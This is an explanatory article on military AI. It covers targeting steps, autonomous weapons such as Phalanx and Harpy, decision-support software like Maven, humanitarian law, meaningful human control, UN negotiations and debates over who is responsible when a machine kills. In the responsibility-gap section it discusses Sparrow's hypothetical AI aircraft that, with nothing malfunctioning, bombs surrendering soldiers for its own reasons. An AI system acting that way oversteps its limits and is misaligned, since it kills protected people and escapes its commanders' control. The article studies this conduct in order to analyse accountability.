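# Human control over lethal decisions in military AI: ethical guidance and binding law

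## What is a lethal decision, and which machines can make one?

Human control over lethal decisions, a subject in military ethics and international law, concerns how much of an attack an armed force may leave to machines, and what the people involved must still know, decide and answer for. Weapons that strike without a person picking each target, such as land mines, are old. But armed forces now put artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons and into the software their staffs use to find and rank targets. States have discussed the weapons at UN meetings since 2014 and still disagree about whether new rules should take the form of a treaty.

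In practice, an attack involves a series of choices, most of them small, though the phrase "lethal decision" suggests a single moment when somebody decides to kill. A machine can make some of these choices while a person makes the rest.

### One attack, step by step

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US Joint Chiefs of Staff manual on choosing and striking targets, divides a fast-moving attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The target might turn out to be a missile launcher on a truck driving through farmland.

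In the find step, a sensor such as a drone camera picks up an object, and staff have to judge whether it deserves attention. They can treat it as a potential target, hand it to colleagues who plan strikes further ahead, keep watching it, or drop it and perhaps add it to the list of things the force must not strike. Image-recognition software can also do this sorting, but then people may never see the objects it discards.

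Fixing the target means confirming what it is and exactly where it is. Staff combine data from several sensors until they have a positive identification, a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the truck will stay exposed. If they mistake a milk tanker for the target, the error will carry through every later step unless someone checks again.

Tracking means keeping the truck in view. It involves a modest choice, such as deciding which truck is the launcher after three go under a bridge and three come out. If the sensors lose the launcher, the staff go back to fixing its position, and sometimes to finding it.

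The fourth step, also named "target", involves the most deliberation. Operations staff check that the truck fits the commander's guidance, that striking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may fire), and that no other restriction protects it. They estimate the harm to civilians, compare weapons and recommend an option. Then someone with the authority approves the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the word "decision" for this approval, and if any single point in the sequence is the lethal decision, it is this one. Still, the person who approves the attack chooses among options that the earlier steps have produced.

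During the engage step, the order goes to a crew or a weapon. Identification continues because the situation on the ground may change. A pilot who sees a bus pull up beside the launcher can hold fire, so even after approval someone can still choose to stop. Finally, staff assess whether the weapon hit and how much damage it did. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise a second strike, which is a new lethal decision.

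These steps can be quick and involve few people. The manual allows for an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons to find and fix a target almost at once, with a much shorter approval process, and for a single platform to carry out the whole sequence. In other attacks, which the military calls deliberate targeting, staff list known targets in advance and schedule strikes against them. They have more time to answer the same questions: what the target is, whether they may strike it, and with what.

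### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person has activated it. The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian organisation that states have mandated, through the Geneva Conventions, to protect and assist people in armed conflict. It also campaigns for new rules on autonomous weapons, which makes it a party to the debate. States have not agreed on one wording. In UN talks they use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) and are still negotiating a characterisation.

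Such a weapon's sensors measure heat, shape, speed, radar emissions or similar properties, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a stored target profile. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, defines the profile as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. This matching does not require AI: mines meet the ICRC definition, and a mine's profile may be no more than a certain weight on a plate.

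The person who activates the weapon therefore chooses a kind of target, an area and a period, but not the particular object. That person will probably not know in advance which object the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes a decision-support system as software that combines sources such as satellite imagery, sensor data, social media posts and mobile phone signals, and presents analyses, predictions or recommendations to people. In targeting, it can produce a ranked list of targets or suggest which weapons to use against them. The system itself applies no force, and a person then approves or rejects each proposal.

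The distinction between the two matters because it changes what the human has to judge. An officer using decision-support software sees a particular target at a known place before anyone fires. The danger is that the officer approves the software's output without adding any judgment, acting as what the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp". Whether this happens in war has to be settled by evidence. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon has to judge every strike it might make before any of those strikes has a definite target, and the danger is that something unforeseen fits the target profile. The distinction also affects diplomacy, because the main UN talks concern weapons and most targeting software falls outside their mandate.

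The line between autonomous and non-autonomous weapons is not very firm. The ICRC notes that a software update or a change in military doctrine could turn a weapon that is not autonomous into one that is. For example, a program might propose targets to an officer and send a drone only if the officer approves. If one setting is changed so that the drone goes unless the officer objects within ten seconds, the officer no longer makes the decision to send it and can only veto it.

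The dispute over whether a machine can make a lethal decision is partly about words. The ICRC objects to saying that autonomous weapons decide anything, arguing that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. Others use "decision" for whatever determines which object is hit, and in that sense both autonomous weapons and mines make decisions. Both sides can agree on what happens inside the weapon but differ over whether selecting a target should count as a decision, and some of the moral argument depends on that.

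### Four systems on the sequence

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends warships at close range against missiles and aircraft that have got past the fleet's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact sheet on the gun, Phalanx automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages these threats and then assesses whether it has destroyed them, which covers the whole sequence from find to assess. People decide when to put the gun in automatic mode, and with guns of this type an operator can generally cancel or suspend an attack. A later version of Phalanx keeps a person in the loop for small boats and helicopters, so the same gun can be an autonomous weapon against some targets, such as missiles, but not against others.

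Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. It homes in on the emissions of air-defence radars. IAI's sales material (2025) describes it as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget", and says that it searches for, identifies and attacks radars, and that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on where the target is. If nobody knows where the radar is, people choose only a type of target and a place to look, before the find step, and do not pick the particular radar that Harpy attacks.

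The third case is a small attack drone whose operator steers it by video. The operator marks a tank and sends the drone in. Enemy jamming then cuts the link, and software on board keeps the drone pointed at the tank until impact. A person has found, identified and approved this target, and the machine does part of the engage step. The ICRC excludes such cases from its definition of autonomous weapons because "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. But with the link gone, the operator can no longer call off the strike if a civilian car stops next to the tank. And if the software can look for a similar vehicle after losing sight of the tank, it is selecting a target, and the drone has become an autonomous weapon. A drone with this ability might look identical from the outside to one without it. Developers have a motive to add the ability, because weapons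 that can search for targets on their own keep working where communications fail, a military advantage that the ICRC acknowledges.

Software that generates target lists works at the other end of the sequence, on finding, fixing and preparing for the target step. A person then approves the strike, and a crew or a weapon carries it out. But the software affects which objects reach that person and in what order.

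| System | What a person chooses | What the machine chooses | Autonomous weapon, on the ICRC definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun, automatic mode | When to switch the mode on; whether to cancel | Which missile or aircraft to fire at, and when | Yes |
| Harpy | The launch and the type of target | Which radar to strike, and when | Yes |
| Drone that has lost its link | The particular target, before the link fails | How to steer onto it | No, unless it can pick a new target |
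| Target-list software | Whether to strike each proposed target | What appears on the list, and how high | No |

### What is in use in 2026

Decision-support software is widely used. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military. It combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. A Pentagon official said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A second official, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

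That is roughly 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. Many staffs work in parallel, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on an approval. Stanley's remark also does not specify how many of the targets the software proposed and how many it only helped people process. Still, the figure shows why the quality of human approval has become a political question. Witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

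Autonomous weapons are also in service, mostly in narrow roles. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can step in. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC sees these limits loosening, however, and lists swarms, "offensive" loitering munitions and a wider range of targets among the current trends. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' assessment from November that drones that pick and strike targets by themselves have appeared in some conflict zones, but not on a wide scale. Activists have reason to stress how far the weapons have spread, so their assessment is a fairly credible upper bound on what is publicly known.

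### Three rules that govern every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to attacks with any weapon. Three of its rules come up often in this debate.

Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target while it is used that way. Once the army returns it, it is a civilian vehicle again, although it looks the same to a camera.

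The proportionality rule prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Striking a supply truck on an empty road raises no difficulty under this rule, but if the driver parks in a crowded market, the expected deaths would far outweigh the value of destroying one truck. The attacker must make this comparison before the strike, based on what is reasonably foreseeable, and the law provides no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

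Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. If a crew can hit the missile launcher now, in a village, or ten minutes later, on open ground, with the same military result, it should wait. Checking for civilians and choosing a weapon with a smaller blast are also precautions, and the ICRC accepts that decision-support software could help with both.

### Binding and non-binding instruments

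These three rules already bind armed forces. Much of the dispute is about whether to add rules written for autonomous weapons and military AI, and what legal form they should take.

A binding instrument is a treaty, or a protocol attached to one, that creates legal duties for the states that consent to it. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons is one example. A state that breaches such a duty is responsible for a wrong under international law. States that have not joined the treaty are generally not bound by it. States adopt or endorse a non-binding instrument, such as a political declaration or a set of principles, without taking on a legal duty. A government that ignores one may damage its reputation or its relations with allies, but it does not break the law by doing so. A non-binding declaration can also repeat an existing legal duty, such as the duty to spare civilians in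 attacks. That duty still binds every state that signs, because it comes from IHL and not from the declaration.

Most of the negotiation takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty adds rules on particular weapons by protocol, and its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. They set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS in 2016. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the group's later task as formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether it will be binding. The ICRC takes part in these discussions and has pressed for binding rules since 2021. Its president and the UN Secretary-General jointly repeated that call in August 2026, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding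 global rules* (2026). In November the CCW's parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News reported, but did not commit to making it binding.

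## When is a human in control of a weapon?

At a UN meeting in September 2026, Austria said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, and Russia called human control an important element in keeping such weapons lawful. According to the unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, they agreed on little else. Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol, while Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Both positions are compatible with the word "control", which could mean that a person approves each strike, understands the weapon before launching it, or can stop it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

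Four made-up cases help to tell the rival accounts apart:

- Engineers bury an anti-vehicle mine under a dirt road to slow an armoured column. It explodes under anything as heavy as a truck. Nobody watches the road, and the mine will still work next year.
- A ship's defence gun is in automatic mode when a missile comes in low at 300 metres a second. The radar picks it up three kilometres out, which leaves ten seconds.
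- A crew launches a loitering munition to look for air-defence radars over 100 square kilometres of farmland for an hour. The crew can call it off by radio but gets no pictures from it.
- Targeting software puts 40 buildings on an officer's screen, each with a label, a map position and a confidence score. The officer approves each one after about ten seconds.

### In, on and out of the loop

The most familiar terms come from engineering, where a control loop is a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot strike a target until that person approves. A person is "on the loop" if they watch a weapon that strikes by itself and can stop it. People are "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene. So the officer is in the loop, the crews of the gun and the munition are on it, and the engineers who laid the mine are out of it.

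This ranking is a poor guide to what these people know. The gun's crew has a few seconds at most to veto, but it knows very well what the gun will hit, because hardly anything else comes at a ship that low and that fast. The officer makes the final decision on every building but may know nothing about number 27 except its label. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives two reasons why a place in the loop is not enough. A person may influence one part of the process but not the parts that matter more morally. Or the person may lack the information or the options to do anything useful, like a worker whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on.

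Being on the loop can give a human just as little control. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2025) told the UN talks that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it. It also depends on what the operator can see. The munition's crew has an hour to cancel but no way of learning that it should.

The loop terms also leave out everything that happened before the weapon began operating on its own. A mine in a fenced and guarded field and a mine on a school bus route are both "out of the loop". It is often unclear which loop people mean, since a crew that approves a launch is in the loop for the mission but out of it for each target. The terms work as shorthand for when a person can intervene, but they don't describe how good the intervention would be.

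### Meaningful human control

Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe that separate matter. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits the group with putting human control at the centre of the debate. The phrase is still in use, including in the full title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a warning to states from November.

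In a background paper for a UN meeting, Article 36 (2016) derived the idea of meaningful human control from two premises. One is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The other is that a human who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not in control in a substantive sense. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it must pass a threshold to count as "meaningful". The paper leaves open exactly where that threshold lies.

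Article 36 did list what would have to be true for control to reach it:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its users can understand how it works.
- Users have accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the place where it will operate.
- A person judges and acts in good time, and can intervene in good time if the weapon runs for long.
- Accountability covers the commander and also the wider system that produces and maintains the weapon.

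Article 36's full demand was for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". Under the law of war, one attack can include several shots at several objects, so the demand does not require a separate decision for each shot. But an attack needs some limits in space and time, and Article 36 worried that autonomy would stretch them. If a commander may treat a week-long hunt across a province as one attack, a single judgement at the start covers every strike that week.

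Among the four cases, the gun is an example of good human control. It has a narrow task, the crew switched it on because missiles were likely, and the engagement is over in seconds. Human control over the mine is poor, despite its very simple technology, because whoever laid it has no information about next year's traffic and cannot step in.

The loitering munition is a harder case. Article 36 held that a machine cannot set its own military objective, and that a person has to assess the specific objective in the circumstances of the time. On a strict reading, a launch by a crew that knows of no particular radar doesn't meet this requirement, because the crew has approved only a category of target. If intelligence had already located a radar battery somewhere in that farmland, the launch could count as an attack on that battery and might meet the requirement.

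The officer looks like the button-presser in the second premise, but Article 36 accepted that the necessary information may come from a larger organisation, provided that it comes together somewhere in an informed judgement. Ten seconds for a final signature might therefore be enough if analysts had spent a day on each building. It would not be enough if the software did the work overnight and nobody has looked since, because nobody would have made an informed judgement.

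### Tracking and tracing

Article 36 offered a list for diplomats to negotiate over. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, wanted a theory that would explain why the items belong on the list and that engineers could design for. They started from an idea in the philosophy of moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's "guidance control". On that view, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go outside and help a stranger but still stay indoors. We excuse the inaction because the process behind it does not respond to reasons.

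Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act. They turn the two parts of guidance control into necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Whether it does depends on how it would have behaved if things had been different. If a commander would hold fire when children were near the target, the system tracks that reason only if it would detect children who were there, would not report children who were not, and would hold fire accordingly. Good results don't prove that a system meets this condition. One image classifier scored well at separating photos of wolves from photos of huskies, but it failed when shown a husky in the snow because it had been detecting snow in the background.

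The tracing condition requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. This understanding can come before the harm, just as we trace a drunk driver's crash back to the decision to drink. Under this condition, nobody is in control if the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon.

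The mine meets the tracing condition, because any combat engineer knows what a pressure fuse does and who will get the blame. It fails the tracking condition, because the fuse would respond to a bus as it does to an armoured vehicle. A fence would help, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count changes to the environment as a way to secure tracking. Their example is separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. The gun meets both conditions on the open sea, provided its crew understands it. The munition responds to radar emissions, which is good enough for tracking in an empty desert. It is not good enough in farmland, where a commander would want to know whether a family lives next to the radar, because the munition would dive either way.

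The tracking test is whether the officer would have rejected a mistaken entry. If the label was wrong and ten seconds were too few to find that out, the approval made no difference to the result. This test is probably the most useful part of the account, because it turns a vague worry about rubber stamps into something an armed force could measure, for instance by planting false entries on a list in an exercise.

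On this account, a war crime can be under meaningful human control. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon because he or she does not care about civilian deaths meets both conditions: the weapon tracks the commander's bad reasons, and everybody knows whom to blame. The account's proponents accept this awkward consequence, replying that control is necessary for acceptable conduct but was never meant to be sufficient. They also leave open whose reasons a system should track, the operator's or those of the designers and lawmakers behind it. The answer could decide the case of the mine, so anyone who writes a rule on this basis will have to settle the question first. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) uses the same framework and tries to clear up an ambiguity in the concept so that designers can apply it.

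### Judgement, control or both

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase leaves out control, which is different from judgement. A commander who studies the intelligence, weighs the risks and launches a weapon that nobody can recall has exercised judgement but has no control after launch. A crew that can recall a munition but receives no pictures from it has a little control but nothing to base a judgement on.

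Governments distinguish judgement from control in different ways. In *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Laura Varella (2025) of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will records three views from an online UN consultation in May 2025. Britain treated judgement as the ability to decide what to do, and control as the means of intervening and of limiting a weapon's effects. South Africa took control to mean direct operation of the weapon, and judgement to mean the higher-level choice to authorise it. Germany thought that control already includes some judgement.

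The UN drafts used "judgement" and "control" together. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 version of the negotiators' working draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed for the use and effects of a LAWS to comply with international law. The group's chair spoke simply of "control and human judgment" when he presented its final report in September 2026. Türkiye put on record that it does not read this as requiring constant direct control, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript.

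Under a "context-appropriate" standard, the necessary amount of control depends on the setting and the legal result. Article 36 had preferred "meaningful" partly because it is general and rests on a principle, whereas words like "appropriate" and "effective" refer to a context or an outcome. The difference could matter a good deal if machines became better than soldiers at sparing civilians. Someone who values control only as a means to lawful results would then have little reason to insist on much of it, while someone who thinks a human owes the target a judgement would still insist on it.

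Here is how the accounts divide on the four cases. The entries apply each account's wording to the details above.

| Case | Loop | Meaningful human control | Tracking and tracing | "Appropriate" judgment (US) | UN draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine on a road | Out | No | Tracing yes, tracking no | Open: someone judged when laying it | No, without a time limit or self-deactivation |
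| Ship's gun | On | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loitering munition | On | Doubtful | Not near civilians | Yes, if the commander weighed the risks | Only with tighter limits |
| Officer with a list | In | No, unless others checked | No, if errors would pass | Open | Not covered |

Even the mine's place in the table is disputed. According to Varella, the United States told the May 2025 consultation that simple contact mines do not identify anything and should fall outside the talks. The UN draft, the main diplomatic text, does not cover the officer because decision-support software is not a weapon, even though the officer's case involves the least human thought per target.

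### The practical levers

Commanders can adjust fairly few things. The December 2025 draft includes most of them: the types of target, the duration, the area, the number of engagements the weapon may carry out by itself, and the means of switching it off.

Limits on target type exclude things whose status can change. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A warship is much less likely than a requisitioned bus to have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

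Area and duration go together. Article 36 argued that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer time always mean less predictability and therefore less control. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that vehicles which the weapon would mistake for its target turn up at a rate of one per ten square kilometres per hour. The number of them that a searching weapon should expect to meet is the rate multiplied by the area and the time:

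expected look-alikes = 0.1 × area in km² × hours

The expected number is ten for a weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for an hour, and about 0.07, or one in every fifteen missions, for a weapon that searches four square kilometres for ten minutes. The rate matters as much as the area and the duration, which is why Article 36 accepts that a large patch of sea may be easier to understand than a small patch of land.

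A cap on engagements limits the damage when the target profile is wrong. If one strike in 20 hits the wrong thing, 40 strikes should produce two errors on average, and the chance of at least one is 87 per cent if the errors are independent. They probably are not, because munitions with the same software will tend to make the same mistake on the same day. Errors will therefore cluster on bad days, so a pause for a human check after the first few strikes would be very useful.

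Being able to switch a weapon off helps if someone is watching, has time to act, and can tell that something is wrong. Where nobody is watching, the draft allows a built-in mechanism, such as one that disarms a mine after a set period. The draft also provides that a weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Otherwise a munition that found nothing in its search area could expand the search beyond the limits its commander set.

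Controls such as a limit on the search area work only if the weapon's effects are predictable, and that depends on where it is used. A mine will reliably explode under a truck, but nobody can predict whose truck it will be. When the December 2025 draft dropped a requirement that effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for its return. The ICRC later argued that testing weapons and making sure they are predictable and reliable is essential to making control meaningful. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, adds the users' own "functional understanding" of the system as a key component. Without that understanding, a crew could set a search area correctly and still not know that the sensor confuses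 weather radars with military ones.

All of these limits make the weapon less useful militarily. Searching weapons were attractive because nobody had to know where the target was, but a munition limited to four square kilometres and ten minutes is useful only to someone who already knows roughly where the radar is. Tight limits therefore restore control largely by turning the attack back into an ordinary one, against a target whose approximate location is already known.

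### Before launch or during the attack

Most of the means of controlling a weapon are settings that a person chooses before launch. Is that enough, or must someone also control it during the attack?

Varella reports that at the May 2025 consultation, Australia, Brazil, France and Germany held that complying with the law does not always require direct control during the attack. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target. France described a framework of limits on time, space and objectives, with more direct control in some situations, for instance to deactivate the weapon when feasible. Russia listed similar limits and added that the choice among them is up to states. The ICRC wants control over the weapon's effects, through a combination of prohibitions and restrictions, but does not ask for constant physical control of the weapon.

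Human Rights Watch agreed that control need not be absolute but placed it much later, "at the time of attack, not long before". Its argument is based on proportionality, because who is near the target and what destroying it would achieve can both change within minutes. By the time the munition attacks, an assessment of the farmland made before takeoff may be up to an hour old.

Scholars had divided in the same way years before. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's summary, Peter Asaro and others insist that a human take a "near-time decision" to start each attack, while Mark Roorda thinks a commander who follows proper targeting procedures before launch keeps sufficient control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in space and time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a procedure can require a general to assess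 software, sensors, enemy hacking and civilian movements at once without making the general able to do it.

The ship's gun is a problem for any strict rule about timing. If a person had to approve each shot at a missile that arrives in ten seconds, the ship might lose the gun's protection. But the crew switched on automatic mode with a current picture of the sea around the ship, so little can have changed. A cruise missile on its way to a fixed bunker poses a different problem, since it too may fly for an hour after the last human decision, yet few people call it uncontrolled. The loitering munition is worse than either because an hour passes and its target is still undetermined. Time since launch therefore seems to be a stand-in for how much could have happened that would change someone's last informed judgement. That may be very little on the open sea even after a long time, but a lot in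 a town after five minutes.

Ireland drew roughly this conclusion at the consultation and suggested that systems on the open sea, with few civilians about, might need less direct control than systems in cities. Human Rights Watch objected that weapons get used outside the settings their defenders first imagine. It recalled that proponents of cluster munitions had said forces could use them safely against tanks in a desert, but states then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. The objection shows that a rule which depends on context needs someone to enforce limits on where the weapon is used, though it does not show that control is lacking in the desert. If a crew can restrict the search area in the weapon's settings, it can easily remove the restriction.

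### Is the term too vague?

Several governments doubt that any of these phrases can guide a soldier or an engineer. In another United Nations transcript, Australia called "meaningful human control" "vague and subject to differing interpretations" and accepted the context-appropriate wording only as a compromise. Russia found that wording subjective as well. The United States argued in May 2025 that states have no shared understanding of any of the terms, and that combining judgement and control in one standard leaves even more room for different interpretations. South Korea, which wants new rules, shared the concern and asked for a footnote or a one-page explanation if the phrase stays.

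The table suggests they have a point. All the accounts allow the ship's gun but differ on the searching munition and the hurried officer, the cases where armed forces most need an answer.

Article 36's *Evaluating human control* calls "meaningful human control" a "placeholder" for the recognition that some capacity for human control is necessary. The group never claimed that the phrase settles such cases. In a 2016 paper, it argued that critics who focus on the word "meaningful" miss the point, because "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states spell out what control consists of. Brazil replied similarly in 2025 that delegations do have different understandings and that it is their job to clear them up.

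A more general defence is that law often relies on imprecise words like these. Drivers must take reasonable care, though no statute lists the right speed for every kind of fog. The law of war already requires commanders to take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" civilian harm, and nobody proposes to delete those rules for being imprecise. A precise rule would also cause problems, because a treaty that capped searches at 30 minutes would forbid some harmless missions at sea while still permitting some terrible ones in a city.

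The comparison only partly supports the defenders' case. "Reasonable" became usable because courts applied it to thousands of crashes and botched surgeries and published their reasons. Very few targeting decisions ever reach a court, and armed forces keep most of the records secret. A new standard for weapons would take much longer to acquire a clear meaning, and that meaning would come mainly from the armed forces it is supposed to restrain. This is a good reason to write specific controls into the text from the start, and both camps more or less accept it. The United States asks for specific measures, and Article 36 told the same consultation that a phrase like "meaningful human control" is an "overarching shorthand" that needs specific obligations to give it substance.

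There is still disagreement about whether a general requirement of human control should supplement the list of specific limits. Suppose a rule limits each munition to one engagement, ten minutes and four square kilometres, and a commander launches 200 of them side by side. Each munition stays within its limits, but no human controls the attack as a whole. A general duty of human control would cover this case even if the drafters had not thought of it. The United States would presumably answer that existing law already covers it, because the commander must still expect the attack to cause no excessive harm, and that a second, vaguer duty would only give states something new to interpret differently.

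## Is it wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill?

Some people value human control only as a way to spare civilians, while others think a human owes the target a judgement. Both groups want human control as long as machines are worse than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, so it can be hard to tell from a speech which group the speaker belongs to. By 2018, objections that do not depend on the state of the technology were gaining prominence among opponents of autonomous weapons, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018).

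A thought experiment can separate the two groups of objections. An army is fighting insurgents in a district where 100,000 civilians live. Human crews would carry out 1,000 strikes and wrongly kill 100 civilians, some because a crew mistook them for fighters and some because a crew was frightened or angry. An autonomous system could carry out the same 1,000 strikes, with the same military results, and wrongly kill 50. Everyone accepts these figures. No real weapon comes with such figures, and only evidence can show how autonomous systems perform in war, but assuming them shows which objections remain when accuracy is not in dispute.

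### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine bombed them because guarding prisoners would be too costly, perhaps, or to frighten the soldiers who were watching. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom we should try instead, and found nobody. His argument runs roughly as follows:

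1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When a weapon really chooses its own targets, its programmers cannot fairly answer for the choice.
3. The commander who sent it cannot fairly answer for the choice either.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. So an army that uses such weapons does not fight justly.

Sparrow bases the demand for an answerable person on respect. He writes that we treat our enemies "like vermin" if nobody takes responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. One objection is that people die in accidents for which nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, give the example of a structurally sound bridge that collapses in a once-in-300-years flood. Sparrow allows for accidents, in war as elsewhere, but he objects to weapons that typically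 leave nobody answerable. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

Sparrow holds the programmers responsible for a weapon's mistakes if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, the buyer accepted the risk. The more a system learns from its own experience, the less influence its programmers have over its choices, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

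Sparrow's claim about commanders is the weakest part of his argument, because armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target. He replies that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses its target, and that it is unjust to blame officers for a choice they could not control. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but not enough to deserve punishment.

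Simpson and Müller think that the comparison with child soldiers proves the opposite. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda, armed them and sent them out to kill. Kony and his adult lieutenants were clearly responsible. The wrong lies in giving a dangerous tool to someone who cannot use it properly, as when a parent gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) also rejects Sparrow's argument, because its conclusion depends on the false claim that commanders have no control over whether the weapons do harm. Unpredictability doesn't excuse commanders either. In a paper for HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, Miller (2025) argues that leaders are morally responsible if they use a weapon that they knew, or should have known, might cause massive loss of life, even where the law has a gap.

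Other philosophers would fill the responsibility gap by assigning responsibility to particular people. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would spread it along the chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept it in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. The relatives would then have a named person to hold responsible. But a general who signs for whatever the machines do might become a scapegoat by accepting blame he or she doesn't deserve.

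The remaining candidate for punishment is the machine itself. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the assumption that there would be no appropriate subject of punishment. Sparrow, however, argues that punishment must make its target suffer, in a way that could move us to pity if the target turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a person. Sending it to war would defeat the purpose of using machines, because its death would matter as much as a soldier's.

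If a system wrongly kills about 50 civilians in 1,000 strikes where human crews would kill 100, an officer who knows this and orders the strikes has as much foresight as any artillery officer. Sparrow's commander lacked that foresight. Still, nobody chose the particular man whom the system mistook for a fighter, and there may be no one to blame for that mistake.

Simpson and Müller accept that this smaller gap exists and call it a "blameworthiness" gap. They explain it using a tolerance level, which is how reliable an engineered system has to be, given its costs, its value and who bears the risk. Suppose regulators accept an anti-malarial drug if no more than one patient in 1,000 hallucinates. The company is responsible when a patient does, because it knowingly sold a product with that effect, but it may have done nothing blameworthy. Nobody can tell from one patient's hallucination whether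 the drug is within tolerance, or from one civilian's death whether a weapon is.

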